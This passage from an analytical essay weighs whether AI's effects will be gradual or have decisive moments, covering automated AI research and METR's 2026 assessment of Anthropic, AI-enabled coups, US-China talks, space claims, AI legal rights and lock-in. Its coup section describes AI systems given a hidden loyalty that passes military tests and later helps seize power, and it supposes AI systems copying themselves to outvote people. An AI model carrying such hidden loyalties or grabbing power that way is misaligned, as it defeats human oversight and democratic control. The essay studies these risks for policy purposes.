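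People may also react to AGI long before it arrives. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks expectations of AGI could also affect the outcome, though they might prevent AGI rather than bring it about. He uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern it. This could happen at different times in Europe, China and the United States, with different results, so he expects several branching points, whereas the gradual accounts describe one long decline.

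These writers did consider resistance. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, though he thought most of them would be badly directed. He also expected some states to "put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution as people's last resort and explain why AI-equipped security forces might defeat it. Jedlička knows this passage but thinks it deals with conflict too briefly. The more important disagreement is about whether resistance would succeed.

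The historical examples don't help him much, since he admits that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will reduce this need, workers will lose bargaining power just as they gain more reason to use it. Screenwriters could stop production by striking in 2023, but they might not be able to in a decade.

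Slow change would make resistance easier to sustain, because a country that restricts AI would fall behind slowly too. If its economy grows at 1% a year while its rivals grow at 3%, it takes about 35 years to fall to half the size it would have reached at their pace. If its rivals grow at 19% a year, as in Christiano's four-year doubling, it takes just over four years. So Christiano's prediction that cautious states will rapidly fall behind fits the very fast growth he expects even in a slow takeoff. It fits much less well with the decades of ordinary diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

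Even if people are likely to resist, the outcome doesn't stay open. Jedlička accepts that a government could suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, delaying change for decades or setting a society's course permanently. He also accepts that society could move toward gradual disempowerment for a long time before any revolt. His branching points would themselves be decisive moments, and people could lose at them. He gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but not to expect that people will be able to reverse a bad outcome.

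### How to tell whether correction still works

The claim that AI will change society gradually doesn't determine how much is at stake. Two people can accept it and still disagree about whether anyone will be able to reverse the changes. Neither data on how fast AI spreads nor the absence of a crisis can settle that disagreement.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly. Governments could track the share of output that goes to wages, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how effectively elections and other democratic procedures still change policy. The wage share would be particularly useful because it has been so stable that a lasting fall would stand out. Total output would be a poor guide, since it could grow rapidly while people lost control of what the economy produced.

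Christiano's argument is a reason not to rely on such figures alone, because capable AI systems could improve a figure without improving what it stands for. A reversal that somebody powerful didn't want would be harder to fake. For example, a welfare office might withdraw a money-saving AI system after claimants proved that it made mistakes, or a court might force a company to give a decision back to its staff. If such reversals keep happening without becoming slower or more expensive as AI spreads, correction is probably still working.

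Organisations could also run drills. A hospital or tax office could switch off its AI systems for a few days, with proper safeguards, to see whether staff could still do the essential work. If they couldn't, the organisation would find out while it still employed people who could train them.

The main step in *Gradual Disempowerment* will eventually be testable too. If governments that get more of their revenue from AI and less from wages respond to their voters as well as other governments do, Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about an important part of the mechanism. Nobody can make that comparison yet because AI companies' sales are too small a part of the economy.

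## Automated AI research as the main exception

Slow adoption, close rivals and institutions that learn from mistakes mostly limit what happens after an AI company releases a model, and have much less effect on what the company does with it beforehand. If its models can do the research that produces better models, the company can improve AI without waiting for hospitals, law firms or factories to reorganise. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is therefore the most important exception to the gradualists' argument, and the leading gradualists treat it as an exception.

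### The laboratory as its own customer

Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades because whole industries have to adapt to it. In an AI lab, the people who build a model can also build the tools that make it useful, test them and reorganize their own work without a customer's approval. They also have a strong motive to move quickly, because faster research could put their company ahead of its competitors.

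Outsiders may never use the models that matter most. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the recent speed-up at Anthropic comes from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A survey of how many firms use AI can't measure this, because one company could hand most of its research to AI while most firms in the country still ignore it.

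The laboratory still depends on the outside economy for chips, electricity and money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish two kinds of feedback. AI can find better ways to train AI, or it can earn money that pays for more chips and data. They expect the second kind, which runs through the wider economy, to be slower. Slow diffusion could therefore hold back AI research if disappointing sales left companies unable to pay for computing power.

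### What the gradualists concede

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes the possibility seriously but said he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

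*AGI is not a milestone*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that although AI already does a significant part of AI research, it can't necessarily speed up that research without limit. Some abilities may require data that people have to collect from one another, or long experience of the real world, and a laboratory can't speed up either. Computing power is limited and expensive. Researchers also concentrate on popular ideas and neglect the ones that might lead to a breakthrough.

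They add "We could be wrong about this", which is why they want an early warning system. They also separate self-improvement from AGI, since either could come well before the other. An AI that was hopeless at running a shop could be excellent at training AI models, so a government that waits for AGI may miss the start of self-improvement.

This concession is larger than it looks, because two people who agree about electric motors, hospitals and courts can still expect very different things from the next five years if they disagree about research inside a few companies.

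Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. But slow adoption is little reassurance about weapons or hacking, because AI can be used for these before it is widely adopted.

### The feedback condition

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow. Ideas usually get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and this might happen faster than AI gets better at finding them.

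A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let r be the number of times the capability of AI software doubles whenever cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, so software that is twice as capable does twice as much research per month. To double the software's capability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Since the AI now works twice as fast, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

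2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Third | 22 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Complete doublings in five years | 3 | 5 | 11 |

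If r is 0.7, progress slows down even though no human has to do any research. If r is 1.4, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about five and a half years. Software can't improve infinitely, so r would have to fall at some point, but eleven doublings would already make the software about 2,000 times as capable as it was at the start.

The border between these two futures lies at r = 1, and nobody would notice crossing it. The second doubling takes about 12.2 months if r is 0.98 and about 11.8 months if r is 1.02. That difference of roughly ten days is far too small to detect in something as hard to measure as AI capability. An explosion could therefore begin even if the gradualists are right that no visible threshold exists.

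The model leaves out that companies keep buying chips, which speeds research up, and still need people for some of the work, which slows it down. It also assumes that r stays constant and that better software raises research output in exact proportion. Cunningham and colleagues drop the last assumption. In their version, progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds staff or chips, provided the product of three numbers exceeds 1: r, how strongly a gain in capability raises research effort, and how strongly better algorithms raise capability.

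Economists can estimate r by comparing how fast research effort grows with how fast algorithms improve. Researchers measure the improvement by how much less computing power a given result takes each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that start at 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models. The figure for the same stage at the largest scale is 2.5-fold, and the highest estimate for the whole process is tenfold. If research effort triples every year, 2.5-fold progress gives an r of about 0.8 and tenfold progress about 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the public data whether full automation would lead to a slowdown or an explosion.

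### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of automation so far. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. A straight line through the two figures would reach 100% in early 2028. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found near-complete automation plausible by the end of 2027, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

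Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The remaining work may also be harder to automate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI may lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth testing. If AI did everything except choose the experiments, research could go only as fast as people chose them.

OpenAI's figures look less dramatic. The writer Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion that they show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

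The feedback can begin before AI can do research on its own. A researcher with a very good AI assistant can find improvements faster, and those improvements make the next assistant better. Measuring the speed of progress is therefore more useful than counting the people still doing the research.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on its investigation inside the company. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts in thezvi's post, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen people.

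METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

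The best score on the public version of the index has risen in a straight line since 2024, with no such change. The two results are compatible because the company's index uses some different tests and includes unreleased models. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before.

The exact multiple depends on judgment calls, such as where the faster trend starts. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made from its earlier scores. If the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times as fast. METR had later models to work with, but such a large difference is a reason not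 to take any single figure too literally.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also summarises METR's reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. But the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

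Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about why the speed-up happened, which is the most important part.

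### Ten times the work for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates the productivity gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the full report.

Cotra notes that capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If methods account for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. She uses a range of two to three times.

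Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In the simple formula she uses, labour and experiments matter equally, and progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast to find better methods two to three times as fast. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks they may need to work about ten times as fast today.

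Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve in informal polls, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The agreement may be a coincidence. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Its May review (METR, 2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

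In July, Kwa (2026) had estimated productivity from the amount of code merged rather than by asking people. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. He noted that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

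Cotra thinks the speed-up could feed on itself, in which case a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. But her calculation can also support the sceptics. If researchers have to work ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, most of the extra work is lost to waiting for experiments and searching for ideas that are harder to find. The value of r was meant to show whether AI can keep multiplying researchers' output fast enough to overcome these losses.

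Cunningham, who also works at METR, and colleagues gave a rough answer in September. They estimated that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Public reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so research productivity would have to grow about sevenfold a year to meet the threshold, while the 9% figure implies a little over threefold.

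By this calculation, the feedback wasn't yet strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues stress that both numbers are very uncertain, and they think the 9% has been rising. They finished the paper before METR published its findings. It would be unwise to rely on a gap this size for long.

### Whether the speed-up will last

Naam's other arguments in September were that better AI adds less and less extra speed, that continued acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money, and that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's findings have weakened the last argument, but the other two are still plausible. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument Noahpinion summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting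 harder to find.

Rising costs don't have to stop a company whose revenue is rising faster, and the leading companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

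The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the main argument for expecting faster progress. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields people can check answers and let AI practise thousands of times. In mathematics, he says, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, though Williams says more cautiously that it "appears to have solved" the problem. Patel adds that an automated researcher would think about ten times as fast as a person and work around the clock, so it could do roughly fifty times as much work in a week.

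The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A computer can check a proof quickly, but testing a new training method may require a large experiment. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, and AI does everything else fifty times as fast. The whole project then finishes only about twice as fast. To speed up research much more than that, Patel's automated researchers would have to run fewer or smaller experiments as well as think faster.

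Some of the gains may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training that are easiest to test. If those parts use half of the computing power for training, even cutting that to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would then slow again until AI could improve the other half.

They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes extraordinarily good at work that a computer can check, including most AI research, but improves much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. METR's evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so it fits this possibility as well as a general explosion. A narrow acceleration would affect the economy less, but it might still produce very dangerous hackers because code is easy to check.

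### Whether slowing down is worth it

In September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. At the time, METR researchers working inside Anthropic were finding that the company had doubled its own pace.

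Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI development would help. He argues on Noahpinion that if some level of AI is enough to start an intelligence explosion, people will eventually reach it. Halving the pace might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he thinks competition makes a halt impossible. He also expects researchers to have no hope of keeping AI safe once the explosion starts.

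Smith also questions whether an explosion would look any different from what is already happening. In about three years, AI went from getting sums wrong to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. Even at the present pace, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years.

He is probably right that the early stages would look ordinary. Someone living through the doublings of 12, 10 and 8 months in the table above might think the industry was just having a few good years. But by the end of the fifth year, that path has had eleven doublings and the steady one five, so the difference eventually matters.

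His claim that slowing down only postpones the explosion is also true in the model, but he underrates what people could do with the delay. Suppose r is 1.4, and a legislature starts work on a law after the fifth doubling, three and a half years in. The law takes eighteen months to pass, during which the software becomes about 90 times as capable. If companies worked at half speed during that period, the software would become only about five times as capable, and the law would be much more likely to still fit the technology. The same slowdown in the first eighteen months would have made far less difference.

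Smith allows that slowing down might let safety research catch up if AI keeps improving at a steady rate. Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1, and therefore whether an explosion is coming, but a slowdown could be useful in either case. The case for slowing down depends on companies and governments using the extra time well and on enough competitors taking part, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful one.

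### A period with no clear first day

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, meeting it requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already met it.

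METR similarly disagreed with Anthropic about the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

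So even with a written threshold and access to the company's private data, well-informed people couldn't agree on whether it had been reached. Automated research is therefore unlikely to provide a decisive moment in the sense of one recognisable event. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning, and METR's investigation is close to what they asked for, but METR published it a year after the acceleration began, at the company's invitation and without most of the best evidence.

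If the feedback stays too weak to sustain itself, automated research will be one more reason AI improves quickly, but not a decisive one. If the feedback becomes strong enough, it will probably create a decisive period of a few years. Choices about who may use the best models, how much research AI may do unsupervised and how fast companies may go would then matter far more than the same choices a decade earlier or later. The evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that such a period has begun, though we would expect to see much the same evidence if it had.

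## Political decisions that could be decisive even under slow change

Slow adoption of AI doesn't rule out decisive moments, because political events can still be sudden. A parliament can pass a law in an afternoon even if the technology it governs took forty years to spread. A coup, a treaty or a constitution has a date, even though nobody can say on which day AI research started to speed up. Such events vary a good deal in how capable AI would have to be, how many people would have to use it, and how long the result would last.

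### Soldiers who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some legislators climbed fences to get in, and within about three hours the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

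*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an existing protection against coups. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the ministries running, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed only the leader, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

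Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to cooperate, each is 90% likely to obey, and the leader gradually replaces them with obedient AI systems.

| Human commanders left | Chance that all of them obey |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12% |
| 15 | 21% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 0 | 100% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because real commanders watch what the others do and a coup can survive a few refusals. But each replacement weakens the protection, and no single one removes it. In this example, a leader who wanted better than even odds would have to replace fourteen of the twenty. The coup would be sudden, but it would resemble what Capoccia and Kelemen call a tipping point, because the best chances to prevent it would have come earlier, while the government was deciding what to automate.

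Replacing soldiers would require very capable AI and reliable robots, but AI wouldn't have to be in wide use. A single government decides how to equip its army, so a country could automate its security forces while most of its hospitals and law firms hardly used AI. The automation could also take twenty years, so a coup that relies on it doesn't require a fast takeoff.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors. Heads of government or military leaders might acquire AI workforces that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. An AI system's developers might give it a secret loyalty, so that it passes the army's tests and later helps them take power. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. Exclusive access depends most on a fast takeoff, because in a slow one rivals would probably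 have similar systems within months. The other two risk factors could develop over many years, especially if one company supplies the whole army.

### Rival centres of power

Gradualists can reply that anyone trying to seize power would have to contend with courts, regional governments, opposition parties, companies and foreign states, which all have some power of their own and would also be getting AI in a slow transition. Someone also has to give an AI system its weapons and authority, and a legislature that doesn't want an automated army can refuse to pay for one. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of choice in mind when they distinguish a system's capability from its power.

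This reply is strong where rivals control their own money, information or force. It is weaker for courts and parliaments, whose decisions take effect only if armed people respect them. The South Korean legislators could end martial law by voting because the soldiers in the building didn't drag them out. Automating the security forces could therefore greatly weaken a parliament without changing its legal powers.

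Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a plot needs every supplier's system to cooperate, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that they all cooperate falls from 50% with one supplier to 12.5% with three.

Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders. It might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts do, but anyone able to retrain it could remove the refusal. A rule about who may retrain it could therefore matter more than anything people do on the day of a coup, even though it would look like a dull procurement regulation, much as Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome looked like an incidental provision.

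### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An international agreement could also be decisive if it settled who may build or use some kind of AI before anyone had a strong interest in breaking it. Diplomats can negotiate one while AI is still fairly weak and little used, as long as they expect AI to become dangerous. This doesn't require a fast takeoff, though fear of one may lead governments to negotiate.

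The United States and China took a small step in September 2026 by setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to create a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

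On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing a narrower rule that covers only major military operations, which might not include an AI-guided strike on a single vehicle. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*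 (2026) is vaguer still. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, without mentioning weapons.

On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit. Three days before the summit, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent expected the two leaders to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

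So far, the talks aren't a decisive moment. Everyone could see the summit, but it had no immediate effects, and either president could abandon the understanding without breaking a written commitment. The incident channel may prove more important. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and it was first useful in a crisis four years later, during the Six-Day War. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's military networks, a quick and credible explanation could prevent a very bad decision.

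The military understanding would not prevent a coup, even if both countries kept to it. It requires a human to be involved, and a coup's leader would meet that requirement, but protection against coups comes from having many people who can each refuse to go along.

### Whether early rules bind later governments

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect much larger founding decisions than these. They think that once AI can do a meaningful part of researchers' work, it could produce a century of technological progress in about a decade, even without recursive self-improvement. One country might become more powerful than all others combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global government to manage the pace of change. In either case, someone would have to design the new institutions. A world constitution could last for an extremely long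 time because no competing state would be left to overturn it.

A temporary lead in reaching space could become permanent, much as temporary military advantages have won lasting territory on Earth. Russia was a modest regional power in the mid-1500s. By 1900 it had expanded its territory fifty-fold, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it has kept much of that land through several political upheavals. The resources in space are far larger, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A country or company that got there first could dominate everyone else without attacking anybody.

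MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that settlers could defend a star system fairly easily, in which case the first allocation of the stars might be permanent. They want governments to agree on rules well before anyone can send the probes. If international law clearly banned exclusive grabs, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

Governments have already banned countries from claiming territory in space, through the Outer Space Treaty. It opened for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, and no country has claimed part of the Moon since. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries did claim the part of orbit above them where satellites stay over one spot on Earth, but other countries didn't accept the claim. Neither case tested the treaty very hard, because land on the Moon has had no commercial value so far and the equatorial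 countries couldn't enforce their claim.

The treaty did less well once companies became interested in mining, because it leaves unclear whether a company owns what it digs up. A second agreement, in 1979, would have treated the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but none of the countries that launch their own astronauts joined it. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens ownership of whatever they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

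The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing one for use against satellites. Russia denied this, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

Early rules seem to influence later governments without fully binding them. The American space mining law disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body, which its drafters would have had little reason to include without the Outer Space Treaty. But where the treaty was unclear about mining, the United States chose the interpretation that suited it. An early treaty on AI would probably have similar effects. It could make some actions harder to defend, and it would work best where other countries could enforce it.

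Governments can write rules for space without AI, long before anyone needs them. But a decisive grab for resources would take highly automated industry in space and a lead long enough to claim the best resources before rivals arrived. If progress were slow, several countries would probably build that industry within a few years of one another and renegotiate the rules. A decisive grab therefore needs something close to a fast takeoff, or at least very fast industrial growth.

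### The legal standing of AI systems

On a particular day, a legislature could also decide to let AI systems own property, sue people or vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to face such questions before anyone knows whether AI systems are conscious.

They see risks in both denying and granting AI systems legal rights. If AI systems can suffer and the law treats them as property, companies might create them in vast numbers with no more regard for their interests than the poultry industry has for its chickens. Companies might also train them to deny having any interests. AI systems with legal rights would start from a stronger position if they ever tried to take over. But rights might also make them less likely to try, since they could pursue their aims openly.

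Voting rights for AI systems would be especially hard to take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. An AI system whose copies doubled every day would outnumber 100 million human voters after 27 days, and could then vote against any attempt to repeal the law that gave it the vote.

To own property, an AI would only need to be able to manage an account and make contracts, which existing agents can partly do. Only a few people would have to use such systems before somebody had a reason to lobby for AI ownership. The change could be decisive without a fast takeoff, because its effect comes from the new owners using their property to defend their rights.

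Some American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws are easier to reverse than a grant of rights would be, because repealing them takes away no one's vote or property. So granting AI systems political rights is a better candidate for a decisive moment than denying those rights. But if the systems can suffer, a later repeal won't undo any harm done to them in the meantime.

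Even an ordinary law can last because people come to rely on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Section 230, a 1996 American law that mostly protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress could have repealed it at any time since, but by the time many politicians wanted to, some of the world's largest companies depended on it.

### Strikes, taxes and the vote

Workers can halt an economy by striking, which gives governments a reason to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people will lose this influence as AI takes over their jobs. Automation is probably gradual because the adoption of AI is slow. But a strike succeeds if the workers can hold out longer than the employer, and how long the employer can hold out can change much faster than the share of work that AI does.

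Suppose a fully staffed port earns 100 a day. It has daily costs of 60 besides wages, and 600 in reserve. During a strike, it pays no wages and handles only the share of cargo that machines can manage alone.

| Share of work automated | Loss per day of strike | How long the port can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 15 days |
| 30% | 30 | 20 days |
| 40% | 20 | 30 days |
| 50% | 10 | 60 days |
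| 55% | 5 | 120 days |
| 60% | 0 | No limit |

If the dockworkers have enough savings for 45 days, they can win a strike at 40% automation but not at 50%. If automation rises by 2 percentage points a year, the ten years from 20% to 40% add only 15 days to the time the port can hold out. Over the next ten years, the port goes from being able to hold out for a month to being able to hold out indefinitely, even though the technology advances no faster.

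The 1981 American air traffic controllers' strike showed how much strikers depend on being hard to replace. About 13,000 controllers went on strike in August. The government kept much of the traffic moving with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers. Large strikes in the United States fell from 187 in 1980 to 54 in 1985, though a recession and factory closures also contributed to the decline.

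Automation can also make the remaining workers more powerful for a while. If machines do 95% of a port's work but ships can't enter without human pilots, a few dozen pilots can close the port. But they would probably use that power to bargain for themselves, and the port would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

Taxes give people influence in a similar way, because governments in most rich countries still get most of their revenue by taxing what people earn and spend. If taxes on a few AI companies could pay for the police, the army and the national debt, a government could withstand a tax revolt, perhaps long before human work had lost its value.

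The point at which workers lose their leverage requires much wider adoption of AI than a coup does, because AI has to keep essential services running without the people who now provide them. It doesn't require a fast takeoff, and it probably has no single date, since ports, schools and tax offices would reach the necessary level of automation in different years. For example, dockworkers might lose a strike in the same month that nurses win one. People's influence would decline gradually, and they would probably disagree about whether the decline had begun.

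Even a slow transition could include decisive political choices. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that Western elites gave more people the vote to avoid revolution. A promise of higher spending wasn't credible because the elites could break it once the unrest had passed, whereas the vote gave people lasting power. Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power could likewise use it while they still have it to get shares in AI companies or a constitutional right to an income. They would then depend on those rights surviving after the government no longer had to fear a strike.

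### Whether AI could make an arrangement permanent

A coup or a founding law matters more the longer its effects last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and they don't think superintelligence is necessary. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

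Their argument starts from why governments have fallen in the past. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Leaders die and their successors want something else, new technologies spread new values, and a regime's own supporters may turn against it. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems needn't age, and automated soldiers loyal to the regime wouldn't join a rebellion. Ageing may matter less than people think, however. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

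The institution would also have to remember what its founders wanted. Written rules are a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the founders about a new dilemma once they are dead. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, either AI systems that have studied the founders' wishes in detail or digital copies of the founders' brains. When a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

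Digital storage can be extremely reliable. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1% chance of damage before the next check, and the system restores the bit by majority vote. The vote goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, about once in 100,000 with five, and about once in 3 million with seven. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

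A harder problem is that AI systems have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting systems to a tested state, having less-experienced copies supervise the others, and letting many copies vote on important decisions. An institution that feared change enough could avoid troubling arguments altogether, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

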